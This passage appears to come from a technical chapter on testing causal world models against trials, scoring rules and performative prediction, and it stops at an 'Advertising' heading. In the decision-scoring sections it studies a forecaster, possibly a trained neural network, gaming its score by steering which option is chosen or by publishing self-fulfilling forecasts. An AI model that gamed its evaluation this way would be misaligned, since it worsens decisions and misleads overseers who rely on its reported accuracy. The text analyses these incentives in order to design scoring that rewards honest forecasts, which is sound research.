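The tablet helps Ana and Dev and makes no difference to Ben and Cleo, so the average treatment effect (ATE) is 0.5. The pharmacist cannot see this table. She gives the tablet to two customers chosen at random and subtracts the recovery rate of the other two from theirs. She gets 1 if she picks Ana and Ben or Ben and Dev, 0.5 if she picks Ana and Dev or Ben and Cleo, and 0 if she picks Ana and Cleo or Cleo and Dev. These six pairs are equally likely, and their results average 0.5. The difference in means is called an unbiased estimate because this average equals the true ATE.

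The same is true in a trial of any size. The treated people are a random sample of all participants, so their average outcome estimates the average Y₁ of the whole group. The untreated people's average outcome estimates the average Y₀ in the same way.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth, as it is in four of the six draws. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright stress this in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). Randomization balances the two groups on average over hypothetical repetitions of the trial, but in any single trial the groups can differ in ways that affect the outcome. The standard error describes the typical size of the resulting error, which shrinks as the trial grows.

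A trial of any size shows only one of each person's two outcomes, so it doesn't reveal any individual's effect. If we replaced the four customers with three whom the tablet helps and one whom it harms, the recovery rates would still be 0.75 with a tablet and 0.25 without. A trial on a million customers with either mix would give the same two rates, so we couldn't learn from it whether the tablet harms anybody.

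### Setting up the test

The evaluator should record the model's prediction, with its uncertainty, before the trial produces any data. Otherwise someone can adjust the model until it agrees with the result. Social scientists already record human forecasts before the results are known. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts posted on a public platform, covering 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate, which is a good reason to test a forecaster's stated uncertainty as well as the forecast.

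How someone asks for a forecast can also affect the answer. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, randomly varied the response format and found that forecasts were mostly robust to it, although a slider with a wider range led to higher forecasts. For a world model that takes questions in words, it seems wise to record the exact wording along with the answer.

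Next, the evaluator fixes the population, action, outcome and time horizon, and the trial must match the prediction on all four. If the model predicts the effect of one tablet on pain after one hour, but trial participants take two tablets and report their pain after three hours, a difference between the predicted and measured effects may not be due to an error in the model.

The trial also has to be large enough. With 400 customers per arm and recovery rates near 0.5, the recovery rate in each arm has a sampling variance of 0.5 × 0.5/400 = 0.000625. The difference between the arms has twice that variance, so its standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If the true effect is 10 points, about 80 per cent of such trials will give an estimate significantly different from zero. If the model correctly predicts 10 points and a rival model predicts 6, the pharmacist needs about 2,450 customers per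 arm to have the same chance of rejecting the rival's prediction.

A result that does not differ significantly from the prediction is weak support for it, because a trial of ten people would almost never find a significant difference, even if the prediction were wrong. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, recommend reversing the test. The evaluator chooses the largest error tolerable in practice, sets the null hypothesis that the model's error is at least that large, and approves the model only if the data reject that hypothesis. With 400 customers per arm, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate, so even a result exactly equal to the prediction could not rule out an error of 6 points.

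Researchers can reduce the noise without recruiting more people by subtracting a predicted outcome from each participant's actual outcome before comparing the arms, as in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026). This removes some of the variation between people. The estimate stays unbiased, however poor the predictions are, if each person's prediction does not depend on that person's own assignment. Predictions that account for half the variance in outcomes would halve the variance of the estimate, as would doubling the number of participants.

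One example from Lowe and colleagues is a trial that made some scientific papers free to read to see whether this increased citations. They had a small language model read the papers' abstracts and judge which of two papers would be cited more. At best, this improved precision about as much as enlarging the sample by nearly 50 per cent would have. The model did badly when they asked it to predict outcomes directly. It predicted that none of 1,003 defendants in a study of reoffending would reoffend, so they switched to comparing pairs there too.

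The predictions can come from any source. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) lists several, including models trained on historical data and simulated "digital twins" of participants. But Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* that simply adding a language model's predictions as covariates can produce confidence intervals that miss the true effect too often. Their method first removes the part of each prediction that participants' ordinary recorded traits already explain, then weights the remainder by how closely it tracks real outcomes.

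The world model under test can supply these predictions. The estimate is unbiased whether or not they are accurate, so a bad model cannot bias the trial's result toward its own forecast.

### Separating the model's error from the trial's noise

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a world model that predicts the effects of many headache remedies. The chain runs a trial of each, with 400 customers per arm and recovery rates near 0.5. For any one trial, let e be the predicted effect minus the true effect, and let ε be the trial's estimate minus the true effect. The gap between prediction and estimate is e − ε, and its mean square is:

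E[(e − ε)²] = E[e²] + E[ε²] − 2E[eε]

If the model's error is unrelated to the trial's noise, the last term is zero. The mean squared gap over the chain's trials is 0.0020. Sampling noise accounts for 0.00125 of this, so the model's own mean squared error is about 0.00075. The square root of that is 0.027, so the model's typical error is about 2.7 percentage points. Without subtracting the noise, the chain would have estimated it at 4.5 points.

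The subtraction needs enough trials to give a precise estimate. If the gaps are roughly normal and independent, a mean squared gap of 0.0020 from 100 trials has a standard error of about 0.00028, so the model's root mean square error could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.6 points. With 20 trials, the standard error is 0.00063, and the subtraction would give a negative result about one time in eight. The trials must also be a fair sample of the predictions the chain cares about, and they won't be if the chain tests only the remedies the model recommended.

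The sampling variance also has to be right. The figure of 0.00125 assumes that the participants are a random sample of the population that the prediction describes. If the prediction is about the participants themselves, the variance can be much smaller. Suppose that half of 800 participants would recover only with the tablet and the other half only without it. Any random split into two arms of 400 then gives equal recovery rates, so the estimated effect is always zero, which is exactly right. Subtracting 0.00125 would therefore understate the model's error. The trial cannot show exactly how much to subtract in such cases, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

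The prediction must not share noise with the trial's estimate of the effect. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a model on randomized tests of advertising at Meta to predict how many extra conversions, such as purchases or page views, each campaign caused per dollar. One of the model's inputs is the average outcome among users in the test group, which is also used to calculate the trial's estimate. If that group happens to buy more than usual by chance, the prediction and the estimate both rise, and the model looks more accurate than it is. The usual remedy is to split the users at random and compute the inputs from one half and the effect from the other. Gordon and colleagues could not do this because they had only campaign totals, but the median experiment had 7.4 million users, so the shared noise was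 probably small.

Across 2,226 results, the model's R², the share of the variation between campaigns that it explains, was 0.88 on campaigns outside its training data. A common industry measure that credits sales to the last ad clicked reached 0.19. With only the information available before a campaign starts, the model's R² was 0.35. This figure matters more for choosing between actions, because the increase from 0.35 to 0.88 came from data that the campaign itself generated, which a planner does not have.

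Noise in the trial estimates also limits the R² a model can reach. If the true effects of the chain's remedies have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 0.0025, and the trial estimates have a variance of 0.0025 + 0.00125 = 0.00375. Even a perfect model would score only 0.0025/0.00375 = 0.67 against the estimates. The chain's model would score 1 − 0.0020/0.00375 = 0.47 against the estimates, but 1 − 0.00075/0.0025 = 0.70 against the true effects. Published scores are hard to compare unless we know which ones correct for noise. *Position* (2025), for example, cites a corrected score for the language model GPT-4, which predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average effects "when adjusting for measurement error".

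Prediction intervals need a similar correction. Suppose the chain's model is well calibrated and gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.4 points on either side of each prediction. That interval should contain the true effect 95 per cent of the time. But the trial estimates are scattered around the predictions with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so only about 77 per cent of them fall inside, and the model appears overconfident. To contain 95 per cent of the estimates, the interval must include the trial noise, which widens it to 8.8 points on either side. A model whose uncorrected intervals contain 95 per cent of the estimates is not well calibrated, because those intervals are too wide and contain almost every true effect.

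### Scoring predictions that differ between people

A world model may predict that the tablet raises one customer's chance of recovery by 15 percentage points and another's by 5. We can't observe the tablet's effect on an individual to check these predictions, but we can give each participant a score that averages to the true effect over any group of similar people.

The simplest is the inverse-probability score. If each person has probability π of getting a tablet, the score is Y/π for those who get one and −Y/(1 − π) for those who don't. With a fair coin, a treated person who recovers scores 2, an untreated person who recovers scores −2, and everyone else scores 0. In a large group, the treated half averages 2 × E[Y₁] and the untreated half averages −2 × E[Y₀], so the overall average is E[Y₁] − E[Y₀].

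These scores are very noisy. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, also describe a doubly robust score, which starts from a predicted effect and corrects it using the person's actual outcome. Let W be 1 for a person who gets the tablet and 0 otherwise, and let m(x, w) be a rough prediction of the outcome for someone with characteristics x under treatment w. The score is:

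m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) + (W − π)/(π(1 − π)) × (Y − m(x, W))

Among the migraine sufferers in the earlier table of diaries, 40 per cent recovered with a tablet and 30 per cent without. If these are the true rates in a trial with a fair coin, and m predicts them correctly, the scores are:

| Migraine sufferer | Inverse-probability score | Doubly robust score |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet, recovered | 2 | 1.3 |
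| Tablet, not recovered | 0 | −0.7 |
| No tablet, recovered | −2 | −1.3 |
| No tablet, not recovered | 0 | 0.7 |

Both columns average 0.1, the true effect, when we weight each row by how often it occurs. The variance is 1.39 for the first column and 0.90 for the second. The entries in the columns are not individual people's effects, which can only be −1, 0 or 1.

In a trial, π is known, so the average stays unbiased even if m is badly wrong, provided that the analyst predicts each person's outcome with an m fitted to other people's data. With observational data, the analyst has to estimate π as well. The score is then approximately unbiased if either the estimate of π or the prediction m is accurate, hence the name "doubly robust", but only if there is no unmeasured confounding.

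An evaluator can also use the scores to check calibration. Xu and Yadlowsky call a model of treatment effects calibrated if, among people for whom it predicts an effect δ, the average effect is δ. Flexible models often fail this check because they overfit and exaggerate effects. To run the check, an evaluator can sort participants into groups by predicted effect and compare each group's average prediction with its average score. If the gaps are squared, they again include noise from the scores. In a group of 200 migraine sufferers, the average doubly robust score has a variance of 0.90/200 = 0.0045, so a perfect model would appear to be off by 6.7 points.

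Xu and Yadlowsky avoid this by multiplying two gaps for each person. One is the person's score minus the prediction, and the other is the average score of everyone else in the group minus the prediction. Both contain the model's error, but their noise comes from different people, so it cancels out on average.

A model that predicts the ATE for everybody is perfectly calibrated, so it passes this check, but it is useless for choosing whom to treat. In the advertising data, by contrast, last-click counts ranked campaigns well (a rank correlation of 0.89 with the trial results) but overstated the average effect by a third.

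Yadlowsky and colleagues test the ranking by sorting people by predicted benefit and computing the average effect in the top fraction u minus the average effect in everyone. Suppose the tablet adds 30 points for a fifth of customers and 5 points for the rest, so the ATE is 10 points. With a perfect ranking, the difference is 20 points at u = 0.2, 5 points at u = 0.5, and zero at u = 1. The AUTOC is the area under the curve of this difference plotted against u. The Qini coefficient is the area after multiplying the curve by u, which gives less weight to small groups at the top. In simulations, the AUTOC was better at detecting benefits confined to a few people, and the Qini coefficient did better when effects varied across most of the population.

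The choice between AUTOC and the Qini coefficient can affect whether one model appears better than another. In online advertising trials from the company Criteo, a model that ranked people by the predicted effect of ads on site visits had a higher AUTOC (0.0171) than one that ranked them by how likely they were to visit anyway (0.0136). The two models had almost the same Qini coefficient because the first model's advantage disappeared beyond the top tenth of users.

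Predicting effects for subgroups also takes much more data than estimating an average effect. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested five ways of ranking patients for intensive blood-pressure treatment, using data on 9,069 patients from the SPRINT trial and 4,535 from the ACCORD-BP trial. If a ranking had to be fitted to data, they fitted it on one trial and scored it on the other. None of the rankings did significantly better than chance in either trial. Perhaps patients benefit about equally, or the recorded characteristics don't predict who benefits, or the trials were too small to tell. Earlier papers had reported that the benefit varied between patients, but Yadlowsky and colleagues wrote to those papers' authors and found problems in the methods or reporting that undermined some of the findings.

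### When participants do not cooperate with the design

Comparing the arms of a randomized experiment measures the effect of being assigned a treatment, which can differ from the effect of taking it when some people don't. Suppose 70 per cent of patients in the tablet arm take the tablet and nobody in the other arm can get one. If the tablet raises recovery by 10 percentage points among those who take it, the arms differ by 7 points. A model that correctly predicted the 10-point effect would then appear to be off by 3 points.

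One solution is to ask the model to predict the effect of handing out tablets, allowing for people who ignore them. The other is to use the assignment as an instrument, like the free samples in the earlier example, and divide the difference by 0.7. Gordon and colleagues used the second method for the ads because only 76 per cent of the test group saw one in the median experiment. Dividing by 0.7 also roughly doubles the sampling variance, from 0.00125 to about 0.0026, and the evaluator must subtract the larger figure when estimating the model's error.

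People who drop out cause a different problem, because their outcomes are missing and they may not be typical. Suppose 360 of the 400 customers in the tablet arm report back and 216 of them have recovered, while all 400 in the other arm report back and 200 have recovered. Among those who reported, the effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points. But the recovery rate in the tablet arm is 54 per cent if all 40 missing customers stayed ill, and 64 per cent if they all recovered. The effect could be anywhere from 4 to 14 points, before allowing for sampling noise. A larger trial with the same dropout rate would not narrow that range, so finding the missing people is worth spending money on.

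Sometimes one participant's treatment affects another's outcome, which researchers call interference. Suppose a navigation company tests its traffic model's prediction about a new routing rule by applying the rule to a random half of drivers. The rule sends them down side streets, which clears the main road, and everyone's journey falls from 30 minutes to 25. Comparing the two groups shows no effect, although the rule saved everyone five minutes. The company could instead randomly choose whole cities to use the rule, but a hundred thousand drivers in twenty cities would then provide closer to twenty independent observations than a hundred thousand.

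### Carrying a result to other people and times

A trial tests a prediction for its participants at the time of the trial. In SPRINT, intensive blood-pressure treatment lowered the risk of major cardiovascular events by 25 per cent (95 per cent interval 11 to 36). In ACCORD-BP, the reduction was 12 per cent (−6 to 27). A model that predicted a 25 per cent reduction for such treatment in general would look accurate after SPRINT but doubtful after ACCORD-BP.

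The intervals overlap, so chance may explain much of the difference. But the trials also differed in ways that could matter. ACCORD-BP enrolled people with type 2 diabetes, whom SPRINT excluded, and its patients were six years younger on average. The trials counted different events and may have adjusted the drugs differently.

Deaton and Cartwright's larger objection is to applying a trial's result in a new setting. A treatment usually works only together with other causes, which may be absent elsewhere. A trial can establish that a treatment worked in one place without showing which other causes it depended on. They conclude that a trial's result is of little use elsewhere without other knowledge about why the effect occurred.

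Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl answer with a theory of transportability, which specifies what that knowledge must include. The analyst draws a causal diagram and marks each variable whose mechanism may differ between the trial population and the target population. An algorithm then determines whether the trial's results, combined with observational data from the target, fix the effect there. In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common some characteristic Z is. Writing P* for probabilities in the target, the formula is:

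P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Suppose the trial finds an effect of 15 points for mild headaches and 5 for migraines. If half the trial's customers have migraines, the average effect is 10 points. At a clinic where 80 per cent of patients have migraines, the same formula gives 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 points. This calculation will be wrong if many of the clinic's patients also take a drug that interferes with aspirin and the trial's customers did not. The analyst should have marked the mechanism for recovery as different at the clinic, and the algorithm would then not have returned this formula.

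An analyst can use the theory to make the assumptions explicit and work out their consequences, but not to decide where to put the marks. On that point, the theory is consistent with much of what Deaton and Cartwright claim.

Evaluators can also test how accurately a model predicts the results of unfamiliar kinds of trials by withholding every trial of one kind from training. When Gordon and colleagues did this, the model's R² was 0.87 for new campaigns by advertisers in its training data and 0.72 for advertisers it had never encountered. Withholding all travel advertisers reduced the R² for them by 25 percentage points. Training on one calendar year and predicting the other reduced it by 21 points, even though all the experiments took place within four months, from November 2019 to March 2020. The Christmas shopping season may explain part of that drop. Evaluators of world models can withhold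 regions, seasons or types of patient in the same way, but this measures only the effects of differences that already exist among the trials.

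## Scoring predictions when people act on them

An adviser often predicts the result of every option, but people then pick one option and see only its result. A randomized trial tests the prediction for each arm, whereas here the predictions for the rejected options go untested. Even if the adviser is honest, the tested predictions are therefore a biased sample of all the predictions. An adviser who wants a good score can also improve it by influencing which option people pick.

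### Why the chosen option tends to disappoint

Suppose a pharmacy chain's world model forecasts the recovery rates of two remedies. Each remedy cures half of the people who take it, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, so the errors average zero. The chain sells the remedy with the higher forecast. At least one forecast is 0.6 three times in four, so the forecast for the chosen remedy averages 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. Since only half the customers recover, the model looks too optimistic by 5 percentage points. The forecasts for rejected remedies are 5 points too low on average, but the chain can't observe this because it doesn't sell those remedies. With ten remedies, the forecast for the chosen one would average almost 10 points too high.

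This bias disappears if the forecasts already allow for the model's own errors, so that remedies with a forecast of 0.6 cure 60 per cent of people, whatever the forecasts for the other remedies. Even then, the chain's records cover mostly remedies with high forecasts and provide little evidence about those with low ones. If the model wrongly gives an excellent remedy a forecast of 0.2, the chain never sells it and the error goes uncorrected.

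### How a forecaster can gain by steering the choice

Suppose the chain pays a consultant to forecast the probability that each of two options will succeed. The consultant knows that option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1. The chain takes the option with the higher forecast and fines the consultant the squared error of that forecast, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

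If the consultant is honest, the chain takes A, and his expected fine is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If he reports 0.05 for A and the true 0.1 for B, the chain takes B, and his expected fine is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Lying reduces his expected fine by more than half and lowers the chain's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1.

The chain can't catch him by checking its records, because over many such decisions, one in ten of the chosen options succeeds, exactly as he forecast. An auditor who compared consultants by their calibration or average error on the chosen options would prefer him to an honest colleague.

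Squared error rewards the forecaster for making the chain take the option that is easier to predict. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) gives a starker case, in which the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability and a bad action leads to one outcome for certain. On the paper's scale, where higher is better, an honest forecast scores 1/m on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

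Forecasters can have other reasons to steer decisions. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each option and the decision-maker acts on the final forecasts. Hanson suggested voiding all bets on the options not taken. But *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders then lose no money by lying about those options.

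*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash et al., 2014) gives an example in which a company uses a prediction market to choose between investing in solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. Traders are paid for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the option the company chooses. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she did not change the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction.

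A neural network doesn't need to want a good score for this to matter. If developers repeatedly keep whichever version scored best on advice that people followed, they may select for steering without intending to. (Training that ignores the consequences of predictions would remove this pressure.)

### Giving every option a chance

The remedy has two parts: the decision-maker must give every option some chance of being taken, and must divide each score by that chance. Suppose the chain takes the option with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other option 5 per cent of the time. The consultant's expected fines are:

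| How the chain chooses and scores | Honest forecasts | A reported as 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher forecast, plain squared error | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Takes the higher forecast 95% of the time, plain squared error | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Takes the higher forecast 95% of the time, squared error divided by the option's chance | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Random choice alone barely helps, because the chain rarely catches the lie about A. Dividing each squared error by the probability that the chain took that option corrects for this. An option taken with probability p contributes p × (expected squared error)/p to the expected fine, so p cancels. The consultant's expected fine is then the sum of the expected squared errors on both options, and his forecasts no longer affect which errors count. If he is honest, the expected fine is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. The lie adds 0.55² ≈ 0.30, the squared difference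 between the true 0.6 and the reported 0.05.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision-maker picks an option by a rule with no randomness, no scoring rule can make honesty the only best policy for a single expert. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for markets. If an option has no chance of being taken, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, so at least one of them has no strict reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues also show that if the decision rule gives every option some chance, honesty can be made the only best policy by dividing each score by the probability with which the rule picked the option taken.

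They compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions that are unlikely to be graded, unless every question might be graded and the rarely graded ones carry proportionally more weight. The decision-maker can see the final forecasts before choosing the probability of taking each action, as long as every probability is above zero.

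### What random choice costs

An option that the chain takes 5 per cent of the time has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. If the chain takes B and it succeeds, the honest consultant's fine is 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, or 49 times his expected fine. This happens only once in 200 decisions, but it accounts for a quarter of the expected fine. The variance of a single fine is about 1.28, compared with 0.16 if the chain chose between A and B by tossing a fair coin. The chain therefore needs about eight times as many decisions as it would with the coin to measure his average error equally well.

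More randomness would reduce the variance but lead to worse decisions. The chain succeeds 60 per cent of the time if it always takes A, 57.5 per cent with the 95–5 split and 35 per cent with the coin. Taking B only once in a hundred decisions lowers its success rate by half a percentage point, but raises the weight to 100.

When the stakes are high, even a small chance of choosing an action that is expected to do harm may be unacceptable. A hospital can't give one patient in twenty a treatment that it expects to kill them. It could choose at random among the treatments that its doctors consider reasonable, but the predictions about the excluded treatments would remain untested.

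Some schemes avoid random choice by asking the expert for less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer have the expert recommend an action and pay him in shares of the project. Suppose a share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the chain offers fractions of one share at prices spread evenly from $0 to $1. The consultant gives the project a 0.6 chance of success under A and a 0.1 chance under B. If he recommends A, he buys every fraction priced below 60 cents per share and expects a profit of 0.6²/2 = $0.18. If he recommends B, he expects only 0.1²/2 = $0.005. He therefore recommends A, and the chain can infer his 0.6 estimate from the amount he buys.

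Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, for the recommended action, a scheme of this kind can strictly reward the forecaster for honesty only about the expected benefit. If it also rewarded him for giving the right probability of a particular side effect, he would favor actions whose side effects are easy to predict. The scheme also doesn't show how well he would have predicted the results of the rejected option. The shares give the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which may be undesirable if the forecaster is a powerful AI system.

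*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) scores forecasts against a proxy that the decision doesn't affect. For example, the decision-maker might run a small pilot study of an option, keep the result secret and ask advisers to predict it. She can then always take the option that looks best. In the paper's simulations, each piece of evidence was right two-thirds of the time, and the system learned to choose about as well as a Bayesian with access to everyone's evidence. However, this method tests forecasts of the pilot's result, and these support a claim about the full decision only if that result is closely related to the decision's outcome.

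### Reusing logged decisions

The same weights let an evaluator learn from decisions that people have already made. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new decision rule would have performed, using records of decisions made under an old one. Let x be the recorded situation, a the action taken and y its outcome. Let μ(a | x) be the probability that the old rule took that action and π(a | x) the probability that the new one would. The estimate is the average over all records of:

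π(a | x)/μ(a | x) × y

Suppose the chain has 10,000 records from the 95–5 split and wants to estimate how often it would have succeeded if it had always taken B. It gives records of A a weight of zero and the roughly 500 records of B a weight of 20. The estimate's standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, roughly what the chain would get from trying B 500 times.

To score a world model, the evaluator replaces y with the error of the model's prediction and weights it by 1/μ(a | x). This estimates the total error over all options in each situation, including those rarely chosen. In the two-remedy example, the average weighted error would correctly be zero, as long as the chain sometimes sold the remedy with the lower forecast.

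For this to work, the log must contain the correct probability of each action, or enough information to estimate it. The conditions for back-door adjustment must also hold, including no unmeasured confounding and positivity, though positivity is needed only for actions the new rule might take. The same action in the same situation must still lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

Logs of people following a model's advice often do not meet these conditions. If staff always took the option with the highest forecast, the other options had zero probability, and weighting cannot recover their outcomes. If staff sometimes overrode the model, the log includes more of the options, but staff probably had reasons for overriding it. For example, a doctor may reject the recommended drug because a patient looks frail. Frailty is then an unmeasured confounder if the log does not record it, and weighting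 will not remove its influence.

Long sequences of actions are even harder to evaluate, because the weights multiply. Suppose a robot chose between two movements at random at each of ten steps, and an engineer wants to evaluate one sequence. On average, only one log in 1,024 will contain it, and that log will have a weight of 1,024. Engineers can reduce the noise by combining the weights with predicted outcomes, as in the doubly robust score, but if no log contains the sequence, they rely on the predictions alone.

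### When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

So far, a forecast has mattered only by changing which option someone takes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the general case, in which using a prediction changes what it is supposed to predict. They call such predictions performative. A forecast q of some event Y = 1 is consistent with its own effects if:

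q = P(Y = 1 | do(publish q))

A value of q that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point, and there may be several. Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes a probability of 0.5 or more, many readers withdraw their money and a run has probability 0.9. If it publishes a lower figure, a run has probability 0.1. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are fixed points. The expected squared error is 0.09 in both cases, so a forecaster judged on accuracy has no reason to choose the forecast that makes a run less likely.

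Other forecasts have no fixed point. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that people often predict an illness in order to prevent it. Suppose a patient's risk of sepsis is 0.4 without antibiotics and 0.1 with them, and doctors give antibiotics if the published risk is at least 0.2. A forecast of 0.2 or more leads to treatment and a risk of 0.1, while a lower forecast leads to no treatment and a risk of 0.4, so no forecast matches the risk that results from it. Retraining on the latest records would make things worse, because the model would alternate between forecasting 0.4 for patients who then get treated and 0.1 for patients who don't.

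This depends on the doctors' sharp threshold. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a fixed point always exists if the outcome's probability changes continuously with the forecast. For example, if the chance of treatment equaled the forecast q, the risk would be 0.4 − 0.3q, which equals q when q is about 0.31.

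Even if there is exactly one fixed point, the usual scoring rules may not give it the best expected score. Suppose publishing q makes the probability of a bank run 0.2 + 0.5q. The only fixed point is 0.4, where the expected squared error is 0.24. If the newspaper publishes 0 instead, the probability of a run is 0.2 and the expected squared error is also 0.2. The false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the unique best policy when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every such rule, there are cases like this where the fixed point does not get the best expected score. In their simulations with the quadratic score, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 per cent. When forecasts have limited influence on a yes-or-no event, they can design rules that bring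 the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but they show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the fixed-point condition to what the Scientist AI publishes. If there are several fixed points, the code around the predictor, called the scaffold, chooses one by explicit criteria that people can audit. For the bank, a safety criterion would favor 0.1. If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the forecast with roughly the smallest gap between the two sides of the equation. For the sepsis patient, that forecast is 0.2, still twice the actual risk after treatment.

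The doctors would do better with two forecasts, P(sepsis | do(antibiotics)) = 0.1 and P(sepsis | do(no antibiotics)) = 0.4. As long as publishing them affects the patient only through the choice of treatment, both stay correct whatever the doctors do. An evaluator should therefore check which action a forecast is conditional on before counting it as wrong. If a hospital gives antibiotics to every patient whose forecast without them is 0.4, and only a tenth of those patients develop sepsis, both the model and the doctors may have succeeded. But the hospital then has no direct test of the forecast for untreated patients.

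### Why self-fulfilling forecasts are weak evidence

Suppose the newspaper publishes a 0.9 chance of a run for each of 100 similar banks, and 90 of them suffer runs. The forecasts are well calibrated. In the newspaper's model, bad loans cause the runs and the forecasts have no effect. In a rival model, readers' panic causes the runs, and the probability of a run is 0.9 after an alarming forecast but only 0.1 without one. Both models give the same probability to everything that happened, so the record doesn't change the odds between them. A regulator would still need to know which is right, because forcing banks to write off bad loans won't prevent runs caused by panic.

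Better statistical tests of the published forecasts don't solve this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that influence the data yet make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways for a predictor to do well, learning and steering. A video service can predict what its users will watch more accurately by learning what they like, or by putting the videos it expects them to watch at the top of the page.

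Retraining a model until its forecasts agree with the results doesn't guarantee a good model either. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, and they give conditions under which retraining reaches such a model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error when each model is scored on the data its own use produces.

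An experimenter has to vary the forecasts to separate the two explanations of the bank runs. The newspaper could withhold its forecast for a random half of the banks without publishing anything false. The model based on bad loans still predicts runs at 90 per cent of those banks, while the panic model predicts runs at 10 per cent. A bank that survives without a forecast multiplies the odds in favor of panic by nine. If alarm at one bank spreads to its neighbors, the newspaper would have to withhold forecasts for whole regions at a time.

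## Checking causal estimates when no experiment can be run

Some randomized experiments can't be run, such as withholding an established treatment from half of a hospital's patients or flooding a city to test a model of its drains. An evaluator then has to compare the world model's prediction with an estimate from existing records, which usually depends on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Researchers have tested how reliable such estimates are by comparing them with trial results for the same effects.

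### Job training

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work program gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. Its operators randomly assigned about half of some 6,600 participants to a control group. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde used the program to test the methods other economists used when they had no experiment. He kept the data on the trainees, replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, and tried to reproduce the trial's result.

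*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that, in the trial, training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. The estimates based on the surveys varied widely, and many were large and negative, implying that training lowered earnings. Tests of how well each statistical model fitted the data did little to identify the accurate ones. The men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the program, and LaLonde's regressions relied on an assumption of straight-line relationships to adjust for that gap.

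In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reanalyzed the data by estimating each man's propensity score, the probability of being in the program given his recorded characteristics, and comparing trainees only with survey respondents who had similar scores. They also limited the analysis to men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees. For this group, the effect measured in the trial was $1,794, and their estimates came close to it. Smith and Todd then applied similar methods to LaLonde's original sample and did not recover the trial's result.

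Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten estimators, several of them based on machine learning. They also trimmed the samples by dropping people who had no close counterpart in the other group, and the estimators then agreed much better. With one survey, their estimates centered on the trial's result for the trimmed group, $1,911. With the other survey, the estimates were all negative although the trial's result was $306, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out chance. Most of the estimates were also negative in LaLonde's original sample of men.

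Agreement between methods is weak evidence against confounding, because all ten estimators adjust for the same recorded characteristics. If adjusting for those characteristics does not remove the confounding, the estimates can all be wrong by a similar amount. The same applies to world models trained on the same logs.

A method can also estimate the average effect accurately but make large errors for particular kinds of people. With the survey that worked best, one method closely matched the trial's average effect before trimming. But the effects it predicted from trainees' characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data. A planner who used the survey-based model to decide whom to train would have turned away more than a quarter of the trainees.

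### Advertising

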